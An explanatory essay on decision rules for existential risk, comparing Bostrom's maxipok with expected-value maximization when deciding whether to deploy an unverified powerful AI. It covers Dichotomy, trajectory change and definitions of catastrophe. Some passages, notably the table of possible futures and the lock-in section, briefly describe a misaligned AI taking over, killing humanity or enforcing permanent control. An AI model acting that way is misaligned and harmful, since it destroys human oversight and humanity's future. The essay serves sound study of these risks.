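# Maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome or maximizing expected value in AI strategy

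## The two rules and the choice they are meant to settle

Suppose a company or a government has built an artificial intelligence (AI) system powerful enough to change the course of history. Its engineers cannot verify that the system will behave as they intend. They also believe that less careful groups will soon build worse systems. They can deploy now, perhaps to head off those rivals, or wait and hope the odds improve. Either way, everyone might die, or humanity might permanently lose most of its potential.

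The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to choose the option most likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, roughly the extinction of humanity or the permanent ruin of its prospects. The more general rule, from decision theory, is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The two rules often lead to the same choice, but when they don't, someone following one could deploy an AI system that someone following the other would keep switched off.

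Versions of this choice are older than current AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined a laboratory that has just built the first general assembler, a machine that constructs objects atom by atom. Destructive self-replicating robots are much easier to make with it than any defence against them, the designs may already be on the internet, and other laboratories are only a few steps behind. If nobody acts, somebody will sooner or later release the robots and destroy the biosphere. Bostrom concluded that responsible states would have to stop the assembler from spreading until defences were ready, by persuasion if possible and by force if not. Writers on AI call such a decisive step a pivotal act. The AI case is harder in one respect, because the holder of an unverified AI system must fear the system itself as well as what other people will do with the technology.

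More recently, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery comparison fits the choice well because the patient has no safe option either. But the paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note to the online version, Bostrom explained that he had set aside the impersonal question of how to minimize existential risk, which is the question maxipok addresses.

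### Catastrophe, probability and value

The fullest statement of the rule comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. An existential risk, on his definition, threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life before its time, or else to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing in a desirable way. An existential catastrophe is what happens when such a risk comes true. Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach:

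- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realization: humanity gets there in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can later put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and then permanently ruins them.

A world that permanently renounced advanced technology would, on this definition, have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its people lived pleasantly. Waiting rather than deploying is therefore not automatically safe, and its value depends on what it eventually leads to. But a long pause is not the same as permanent stagnation. Bostrom regards a delay of even several million years as brief, provided that humanity gets onto a good track at the end of it.

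Bostrom illustrates the point with a rocket in mid-air. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it stays up for longer but crashes when the fuel runs out. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. The analogy shows that one should judge an option by the whole path that follows from it, not by how dangerous next year looks. It does not show that humanity should hurry, and he adds that, unlike the rocket's fuel problem, the problem of minimizing existential risk has no known solution.

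Probability here means the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence now available. A cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, even if it turns out to be empty. Likewise, the first atomic test counted as an existential risk at the time because some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have done so.

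When an AI system's makers cannot verify it, both rules need an overall probability of catastrophe that includes the chance that the safety analysis is wrong. Bostrom points out that a reassuring analysis may contain a hidden flaw, and that the chance of such a flaw can easily exceed the small risk that the analysis reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's tests put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but that there is a 5% chance the tests rest on a crucial mistake, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The overall probability is then about 1.1%, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong.

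Assigning value requires an ethical judgement, and Bostrom deliberately uses a simple one. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Philosophers dispute each of these assumptions. Bostrom uses them as a starting point and thinks they could be relaxed.

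### How Bostrom gets from expected value to maxipok

If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at any one time, each living about a century, then at least 10¹⁶ potential human lives are at stake. Bostrom treats this as a conservative lower bound because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. His estimate rises to 10³⁴ years of life with space settlement and 10⁵⁴ with minds that run on computers, but the argument holds without numbers that large.

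An action that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) has an expected value of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives. That is a hundred times the value of saving a million people, from a change in risk far too small to measure. If this estimate is right, almost any effect an action has on existential risk will outweigh its other effects, and a person who wants to maximize expected value can simplify the decision by considering only that risk.

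Bostrom therefore proposes maxipok, the rule "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An outcome counts as OK if humanity avoids existential catastrophe, however modest the result is otherwise, though other writers define acceptability differently. In slides for a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, he stated the rule as a formula: take the action for which the probability of existential catastrophe, given that action, is lowest.

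Maxipok began as a shortcut to maximizing expected value. This is clearest in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argues that the utilitarian instruction to maximize expected aggregate utility "can be simplified to the maxim 'Minimize existential risk!'" Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay in settling space that people can realistically influence lasts for years or decades, so reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The paper therefore rejects the idea that utilitarians should want technology to advance as fast as possible, even though each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom makes an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive, since they must weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty that existing people will grow old and die during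 the delay.

In 2013 Bostrom calls the rule at best a "rule of thumb" and denies that it is a principle "of absolute validity", because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. He says it applies when someone acts out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and that it coincides with the right decision only "given certain assumptions". He also notes that theories that add up value this way have unsolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. The problem with small chances is less of a concern for the choice between deploying and waiting than for many other uses of the 10¹⁶ argument, because a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system is probably comparing risks that differ by whole percentage points.

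Critics have nonetheless targeted a stronger rule than the one in the 2013 text. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against maxipok understood as the view that altruists who care equally about all times should make existential risk reduction their sole priority. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarizes the paper, replied that a heuristic cannot be true or false, and that one can only ask how often it gives good answers compared with the other heuristics people might have used. This seems fair as an account of what Bostrom wrote in 2013, but less so for 2003, when he told utilitarians to make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". The commenter concedes that Bostrom sometimes writes in support of the stronger view.

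### Two rules that maxipok is not

Maxipok is quite different from maximin, the similar-sounding rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Bostrom rejects maximin because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. No action removes existential risk entirely: a vacuum collapse triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every action, so maximin favors whichever action would go best if extinction were about to happen, which Bostrom observes would be holding a party. Maximin does not help the developer in the opening example either. Both deploying and waiting could end in extinction, so the rule cannot distinguish a 1% chance of it from a 90% chance, even though those probabilities are what the developer most needs to compare.

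Maxipok is also different from keeping the human species alive. By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, and he thinks our descendants could change so much that they no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens* without anything having gone wrong. Some humans could also survive in a future that maxipok counts as a failure. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, that takes over and creates a future of almost no value but conserves some humans, much as people have conserved giant pandas. The paper also considers maximizing the chance that *human-originating civilization* survives. This rule gives different answers from the other two, because a civilization of machines that had killed every human would still count as human-originating. The table applies the three tests to four possible futures.

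| Possible future | Does the human species survive? | Does human-originating civilization survive? | Is the outcome OK in Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over, keeps some humans, and creates almost nothing of value | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI kills everyone and builds a nearly worthless civilization of its own | No | Yes | No |
| People settle permanently into a global totalitarian regime | Yes | Yes | No |
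| Our descendants change beyond *Homo sapiens* and flourish | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are the outcomes that a developer of dangerous AI has most reason to fear. The first outcome passes a test of species survival, and both pass a test of civilizational survival.

### Notation

Three quantities are enough to compare the rules. For a given option, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which can be called the success probability. Let K be the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses both of these symbols. Let L be the expected value of the future if catastrophe occurs. The expected value of the option is then

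EV = P·K + (1 − P)·L.

Someone following maxipok compares options by P alone, while someone maximizing expected value uses the whole expression. Writers often set L to zero, which is reasonable if catastrophe means a dead or empty world. L can also be negative, for instance if the future contains vast suffering.

Suppose a good future is worth 100, whichever option leads to it, and catastrophe is worth 0. The developer thinks that waiting gives a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that deploying gives 40%. Waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 = 30 and deploying has 0.4 × 100 = 40. Both rules favour deploying, even though it has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. Maxipok favours the option with the smallest total risk, which can still be very large when every option is bad.

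Rewriting the formula as EV = L + P·(K − L) shows when the shortcut works. If K and L are the same for every option, and K is larger than L, the option with the highest P also has the highest expected value. Bostrom's calculation with 10¹⁶ lives has this form, since he multiplies a tiny change in P by a fixed stake. His later defence of the rule relies on a view now known as Dichotomy, in which likely futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, so K hardly varies. But deploying a powerful AI system might well change K, because the people or machines that end up in control could shape everything that follows.

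It is then unclear which rule accepts more danger. A very large K could lead someone who maximizes expected value to gamble on a lower P, which maxipok forbids. The same person might also reject an increase in P that makes the surviving future much worse, while maxipok would require accepting it. The formula also averages over many possible futures, although the developer will decide once and everyone will live with a single result. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether an average is the right guide to a choice that nobody can repeat, or learn from if it goes wrong.

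## When the two rules agree and when they differ

Maxipok is a way of maximizing expected value on a scale that assigns 1 to every outcome that avoids existential catastrophe and 0 to every other outcome. If an option has probability P of avoiding existential catastrophe, its expected value on this scale is 1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P. Maxipok therefore treats all acceptable futures as equally good and all catastrophes as equally bad.

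The scale can be inaccurate and still rank the options correctly. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the order unchanged, so valuing acceptable futures at 100 and catastrophes at 20 gives the same ranking as valuing them at 1 and 0. The two rules can also agree when acceptable futures differ greatly in value, because K and L are averages. A developer might think that survival could lead to anything from a dull future to a magnificent one. If deploying and waiting would lead to the same mix of these futures, K is the same for both options, and the rules must agree as long as L is also the same for both and lower than K.

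Treating L as fixed is easier if every catastrophe is about as bad as extinction. *Against Maxipok* describes existential catastrophe in roughly those terms, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that analysts also worry about outcomes that leave people alive but "would be similarly bad". Some futures might be worse than extinction, which complicates this, but the rules' main disagreement already appears when L is zero.

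### The break-even condition

Suppose option A has a lower success probability than option B. Maxipok picks B. If L is zero, A has the higher expected value when P_A·K_A is greater than P_B·K_B, or equivalently when

K_A / K_B > P_B / P_A.

The riskier option has the higher expected value if its acceptable futures are better by a factor greater than the ratio of the two success probabilities. In the earlier example, waiting has a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe and deploying has a 40% chance. The ratio is 4/3, so waiting has the higher expected value only if the futures in which it avoids catastrophe are on average more than a third better than those in which deploying does. This could happen if deployment put one company permanently in charge of the world. If a future without catastrophe were worth 100 after waiting and 70 after deploying, waiting would have an expected value of 30 and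 deploying 28, but maxipok would still require deployment.

The philosopher William MacAskill described a starker choice in a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). The first option is a very happy civilization that is certain to come about, stays within the solar system and lasts about five billion years. The second is a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a civilization of the same kind but 20 times the size. The first option is 10 times as likely to succeed, but if 20 times the size means 20 times the value, the gamble has twice the expected value.

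MacAskill thought it "problematic to choose the gamble". Someone who agrees could follow maxipok, which picks the sure thing, or keep maximizing expected value but deny that value grows in proportion to a civilization's size. Both rules pick the sure thing if the larger civilization is worth less than 10 times as much as the smaller one. MacAskill added that views on which extra size adds less and less value also have serious problems, and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

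The condition depends on a ratio, so the same increase in P can justify a much larger reduction in K when P starts out low. The table shows how much of K one could give up to raise P by one percentage point.

| P before | P after | Largest loss in K that the increase can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% |

The quality of the surviving future is therefore most likely to change the decision when all the options are fairly safe, and least likely when one option is several times more likely to succeed than the others.

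### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money they control. With L set to zero, the gain in expected value is P_x·K_x − P_b·K_b. Adding and subtracting P_x·K_b gives

gain = (P_x − P_b)·K_b + P_x·(K_x − K_b).

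An action's impact has two parts. Its existential impact comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

The main example is called Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments can unite under a strong central authority, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But this would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

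Let a surviving future without the world government be worth 1. Forming the government raises P from 0.99 to 1 and lowers K from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes the expected future worse. (One could also divide the total as +0.0095 and −0.0495, by using K_x in the first part and P_b in the second. The total is the same either way.)

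The result depends on the numbers. If the government removed a 5% risk instead of a 1% risk, its expected benefit would equal its harm. The example also counts only one century of danger. If a 1% risk returned every century, the accumulated risk would exceed 5% during the sixth century, and the government's expected benefit would then exceed its harm. Strong World Government proves that following maxipok can lead to a harmful action. Whether real proposals resemble it depends on how long the danger would last without them and whether the damage they do is permanent.

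MacAskill and Assadi also think that maxipok leads people to overlook good opportunities. For example, spreading power more widely among the institutions that govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might improve K. Writing expiry dates into major treaties might also improve it, as might banning the settlement of space until people have thought about how to divide it. Many such measures would also affect P, and a thorough comparison would have to estimate both effects.

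### Bostrom's exchange with Beckstead

This disagreement goes back to at least 2013, when Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* accepted that the long-term future matters most but denied that Bostrom had shown that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Beckstead called any lasting change in the course of the world's development a "trajectory change". Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example. Lesser ones include the rise of Christianity and the drafting of the US Constitution, which still affect the world and could easily have gone differently.

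Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future one millionth better. But the bigger problem is not always the better one to work on, because it also matters how much others are already doing and how much difference more effort would make. He proposed replacing the aim of reducing existential risk with the broader aim of improving the world's trajectory. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* restates this aim in terms close to K, as making humanity's trajectory as good as possible if humanity survives into the distant future.

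Bostrom replied in an email that Beckstead published below the post. He complained that one can go on weakening a principle until it amounts only to "maximize expected good", at which point a philosopher could rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". He added that many bad trajectories already count as existential catastrophes. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many equally plausible scenarios varied continuously in value, one would need "a more complicated calculation". Bostrom suggested that the simple version might be enough because extinction is "quite dichotomous" and many sufficiently good civilizations might over time "asymptote to the optimal track".

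In the same email, Bostrom accepted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously in some scenarios, with corresponding effects on the value of the long-term future. So even in 2013 he accepted that K might change. Beckstead answered that unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilizations converge on something close to the best outcome, the astronomical waste argument alone cannot show that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes. This seems right, because the argument depends on the enormous size of the future, which multiplies the value of an action's effects on trajectory just as much as its effects on existential risk.

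### What Dichotomy claims

MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's remark about two categories into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. It concerns how much value the universe gains or loses because of humans and any intelligent life that originates with them. According to Dichotomy, the probability distribution of this amount is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Much of the probability lies near zero, much of it in a region of high positive value, and very little in between. Because Dichotomy covers every action we could take, it is a much stronger claim than that futures currently fall into two groups. It would be false if anyone could make an intermediate future likely.

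Dichotomy alone does not imply maxipok, so MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions that they regard as fairly harmless: that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the catastrophic group, and that differences in value within each group are small compared with the gap between the groups. Trajectory impact can then make little difference, so an action that does nearly as much good as any other must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. They treat the general claim as a precise version of maxipok, restricted to the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future.

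Under the break-even condition, even Dichotomy justifies maxipok only approximately. If the average surviving future is worth between 95 and 100 whatever anyone does, the two rules can disagree only about options whose success probabilities are within about 5% of each other in relative terms. But a particular decision may require a much weaker assumption than Dichotomy. A developer comparing a 30% chance of success with a 40% chance can safely follow maxipok as long as deployment would not reduce K by more than a quarter, which still allows surviving futures to vary a great deal.

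### Three arguments for Dichotomy

One argument develops Bostrom's remark about the optimal track. Perhaps any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will eventually achieve 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. People might converge because they work out what is morally right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes all surviving societies in the same direction.

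MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator with complete control. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep his present goals. Cultural evolution would not constrain him either, because he would have no competitors. Without a dictator, people could still misunderstand morality or put their own interests first. People in an advanced civilization would probably understand evolutionary pressures and could coordinate to resist them.

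A more interesting version of the convergence argument comes from economics. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. Each extra unit of personal spending adds less satisfaction than the last, while g rises roughly in a straight line. Once people are enormously rich, an extra unit of resources would therefore add more satisfaction if spent on moral goods, so even those who care only slightly about morality would spend nearly everything on it.

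If this argument works, most resources will go to whichever desires have no limit, and these need not be moral. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. Desires that each person could satisfy individually might still have no limit collectively, as when many people each want to be the richest. Even a rich person who is sincerely trying to do good might spend a galaxy's resources on temples to their god.

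Dichotomy could also follow from an upper limit on how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi write this as V = f(total wellbeing), where f always increases but never passes a ceiling. If f is the hyperbolic tangent, for example, 3 units of wellbeing have a value of about 0.995 and 300 units have a value of almost exactly 1, so multiplying total wellbeing by 100 raises the future's value by only about half a percent. If the ceiling is low enough, nearly any flourishing civilization will come close to it, and K will hardly vary.

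Common sense gives some support to the view that value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi consider a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth. They doubt that any future is so good that we should give this one up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% chance of extinction. A ceiling on value would also explain why people should refuse bets on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

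But the ceiling has to be in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving futures to get close to it, yet high enough that the world is not close to it already, or there would be little reason to worry so much about losing the future. Bounded theories also make today's choices depend on how much value exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilizations, which seems absurd. If that background value is very large, nothing we do changes the total by much, and a curve is almost straight over small changes, so someone with a bounded theory would act much like someone with an unbounded one. Even if goodness has a ceiling, badness may have no floor, since it seems that a terrible future can always be made worse by making it bigger. Some futures would then spread out along a long negative tail instead of forming a second tight group.

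The third argument for Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than almost all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Extremity of the Best, and they call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". They count the claim as true if uses within 10% of the very best are worth more than a thousand times as much per unit as the average of the other positive uses. If the claim is true, a civilization that made anything other than valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with one that made it.

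The claim should be assessed against the things future people are likely to make on purpose. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless is a poor argument for it, because nearly all possible arrangements also fail to be a working car, and people still make working cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that a few experiences may be far more intense than the rest, though a ratio of two is far below a thousand. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are far better than others. For example, holding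 newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but still many times better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment. You can have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience any mind could have, with the rest of the ten years neither good nor bad. Three days is roughly a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about a thousand times better than the best they have had. But this may reflect a lack of imagination, because humans did not evolve to be happy and other minds might be capable of much more happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about Extremity of the Best, so it is the most open of the three supports.

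### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best uses of resources are extremely good, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If groups that make valorium hold 30% of the resources and everyone else makes things of negligible value, the future has about 30% of the value it could have had. If somebody raised that share to 31% before the division became permanent, K would increase by about a thirtieth and P would not change. MacAskill and Assadi add that individuals could likewise divide their own wealth between selfish and moral projects.

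The objection is strongest when there are few groups. A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that if space were divided among a vast number of independent groups, the total value would depend on an average that nobody could easily shift. Most futures that reached that point would be about equally valuable, so the priority would again be to reach it without a catastrophe. A developer of powerful AI is more likely to face the case with few groups, because deployment could decide which of a handful of companies or governments has lasting power.

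The other general objection is about uncertainty. Someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over a distribution with two peaks and others without them, and the average will usually have a good deal of probability between the peaks. In Strong World Government, suppose the 5% loss happens only if Dichotomy is false. Anyone who thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it is false should expect to lose more than 1% of K, which is enough to reject the government. Maxipok gives the right answer here only for people who are at least 80% sure of Dichotomy.

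MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick, because good futures might be worth much more if Dichotomy is true. Suppose they would be worth ten times as much and someone gives Dichotomy a 50% chance. The world government's expected effect is then 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.04 = +0.03, and it becomes the better choice again.

This reply requires a way to compare amounts of value across moral theories that disagree about what value is. Philosophers have proposed several methods, such as treating the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes as equal on every theory. MacAskill and Assadi consider five of them and find that a low ceiling on value never makes the best outcomes more valuable than they would be without one, but that Extremity of the Best does raise the stakes on two of the five. If that gives the thousandfold version extra weight, however, a version on which the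 best uses are a hundred thousand times better deserves more weight still, and a version with a factor of ten billion deserves even more. It would be hard to justify being a hundred times less confident in each version than in the one before, so the most extreme theories dominate the calculation and the expected value may not be finite.

### Whether smaller changes last

Maxipok could still be a good rule without Dichotomy if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. Dictatorships and wars might make an enormous difference for centuries, but later generations might undo their effects within a million years. K would then be nearly the same for every option. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a bad regime would then be temporary too, so this argument would justify maximizing the survival of human-originating civilization instead of following Maxipok.

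They also think that this century could bring lock-in, a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check their present goals against an earlier version. Space settlement could also cause lock-in. Given the distances involved, it seems plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much stronger attacker, and if so, whoever settles first may stay forever. Temporary power could also lead to lock-in. A dictator who seizes power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then develop AGI in time to make the regime permanent.

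Specialists disagree about how likely this is. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill said that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, although he said he had not thought about it much and that the answer depends on what counts as lock-in. Another participant, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, estimated that without one there is about a 90% chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century. On Colbourn's figure, a policy that raised the chance of survival from 10% to 20% would be worth having even if it reduced K by almost half, so people who share his view of the risk have little reason to argue about Dichotomy.

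In a forum comment, MacAskill gave two estimates that are better evidence against a rule based only on whether space colonization happens than against maxipok. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of its civilization at more than 50%. The first figure is low partly because he thinks an AI that disempowered humanity would still go to the stars. Many such takeovers are existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition, so preventing them raises the probability of an OK outcome, which is what maxipok maximizes. The abstract of *Astronomical Waste* did describe safety as "the probability that colonization will eventually occur", but Bostrom's later definition of an OK outcome is more demanding.

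### A false principle or a poor guide

The commenter who described maxipok as a heuristic also pointed out a gap in the case against it. Maxipok fails as a principle if there is even one sufficiently important decision in which the best action is far from the best at reducing existential risk. Strong World Government would be enough, if anything like it could really happen. But that wouldn't show that maxipok is a poor guide, which depends on who is making the decision, what they would do without the rule, and how often each approach would lead them to the wrong choice.

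*Against Maxipok* proposes that people work on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. The commenter replied that the paper doesn't show that people who pursued these challenges would do better, on average, than people who followed maxipok. They also suggested that a weaker form of Dichotomy might hold, in which *most* of the things that could become locked in and would predictably make the future worse would leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value. Those would be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The commenter accepted that there are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a good civilization and a worthless one, but a rule of thumb can have some exceptions and still be useful.

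Maxipok also has an advantage when people are bad at estimating K. Suppose deploying has a 40% chance of success, waiting has a 30% chance, and K is the same for both. A developer who mistakenly thinks waiting would lead to a future twice as good will calculate an expected value of 60 for waiting and 40 for deploying, and choose the worse option. A developer who ignores K will choose to deploy, which is correct. An ideal reasoner would give little weight to such an unreliable estimate, but real organizations may not. If K really differed by a factor of ten, ignoring it would be the more serious mistake.

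One reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when we don't even know whether to slow AI development or push ahead before less careful groups succeed. This is a real difficulty, but it isn't a reason to prefer maximizing expected value, which requires the same estimate of P plus an estimate of K.

For a philanthropist, the best argument against maxipok concerns what other people are already doing. In the debate Tremlett hosted, MacAskill noted that the US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, he calculated, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. Other participants doubted that the figure could support this conclusion. MacAskill argued that there is huge latent demand for preventing extinction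 and almost none for making good use of distant galaxies, so an extra dollar might achieve more if it went towards K.

That argument helps a developer much less in deciding whether to release a dangerous system, because that decision could change P by several percentage points however much anyone else is spending. The developer also has an interest in the answer. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in the same debate, gave what he called a cynical and oversimplified view that trajectory changes are "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". A company that expects to shape the future will probably expect that future to be good, and may therefore accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Maxipok rules out that reasoning. It also rules out waiting when deploying is more likely to avoid a catastrophe, even if a more modest company thinks its own permanent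 control would make the future much worse.

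## Where the line of acceptability is drawn

Anyone who follows maxipok has to decide which outcomes count as acceptable before comparing probabilities, and where they draw the line can change which option satisfies the rule. Suppose a government can either deploy a powerful AI system or enforce a worldwide halt on its development. Humanity might then flourish, survive under a stagnant authoritarian regime, go extinct, or end up in a future of vast suffering. The table gives made-up values and probabilities for each outcome.

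| Outcome | Value | Probability after deployment | Probability after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 40% | 10% |
| Stagnant authoritarian survival | 10 | 5% | 80% |
| Extinction | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Vast suffering | −50 | 5% | 0% |

If stagnant survival counts as acceptable, the halt has a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome and deployment has a 45% chance, so maxipok recommends the halt. If it doesn't count, the halt's chance falls to 10% and deployment's to 40%, so maxipok recommends deployment. The government's beliefs about what will happen and how good each outcome would be are the same in both cases.

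Someone maximizing expected value doesn't need a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. Deployment has an expected value of 40 + 0.5 + 0 − 2.5 = 38 and the halt has an expected value of 10 + 8 = 18, so deployment has the higher expected value wherever the line is drawn.

Moving the line only changes which differences in value maxipok leaves out. With the line below stagnant survival, the average acceptable future (K) is worth 90 after deployment and 20 after a halt. With the line above it, K is 100 for both options, but the average catastrophe (L) is worth about 9 after a halt and about −3 after deployment. Maxipok with the stricter line happens to favor the same option as expected value here, but it wouldn't if deployment were more dangerous. If the chance of flourishing after deployment were 15% and the chance of extinction 75%, the expected value would be 13 for deployment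 and 18 for a halt. Maxipok with the stricter line would still favor deployment, because the chance of flourishing would be 15% after deployment and 10% after a halt.

### Rival definitions of catastrophe

Under Bostrom's definition, the stagnant regime is an existential catastrophe if it permanently keeps humanity from technological maturity. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. The test is purely descriptive, so the regime would be classified the same way if its future were worth 60 instead of 10.

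A regime that did reach technological maturity would count as a flawed realization only if it allowed just "a small part" of the possible value. Bostrom gives no figure for this. A future worth 10 out of a possible 100 probably qualifies, but it is much less clear whether one worth 40 does.

Permanence is also hard to judge in advance. Bostrom notes that the longer the period one considers, the less likely humanity is to stay on a plateau, because it will eventually either advance to technological maturity or collapse. If q is the chance that the stagnant regime eventually gives way to flourishing, the halt succeeds with probability 10% + 80% × q and deployment with probability 40% + 5% × q, so maxipok favours the halt when q is above 40%. If regimes that never give way are still worth 10, the halt has the higher expected value when q is above about 30%. A government that puts q at 35% would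 therefore deploy under maxipok but halt if it maximized expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, used a similar case to argue for a different definition. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. It seems right to call this an existential catastrophe, because people should try to avoid it for the same reasons they should try to avoid extinction. But calling it one is odd if humanity does escape, since the loss of potential was not permanent.

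"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" proposes that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". On this definition, falling under a totalitarian regime is one catastrophe, and losing the hope of escape later is a second. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

This definition brings maxipok close to maximizing expected value, because applying it requires an estimate of how much expected value each possible event would destroy. The two rules still differ, since under maxipok losses of 95% and 100% count the same and a loss just below the cut-off doesn't count at all. The new definition also removes much of maxipok's practical appeal, because people who must estimate the value of the future to identify catastrophes could use the same estimates to compare their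 options directly.

Greaves reached a similar definition by asking what "potential" could mean. If it meant the value of the best future still possible, humanity would lose no potential under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, because the best possible future would be as good as before. Even extinction might not reduce potential in this sense, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back. Greaves concluded that definitions based on potential make sense only if they amount to definitions based on expected value.

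In Greaves's version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. She suggested 90% for α but said 50% would also be reasonable, because the concept is vague.

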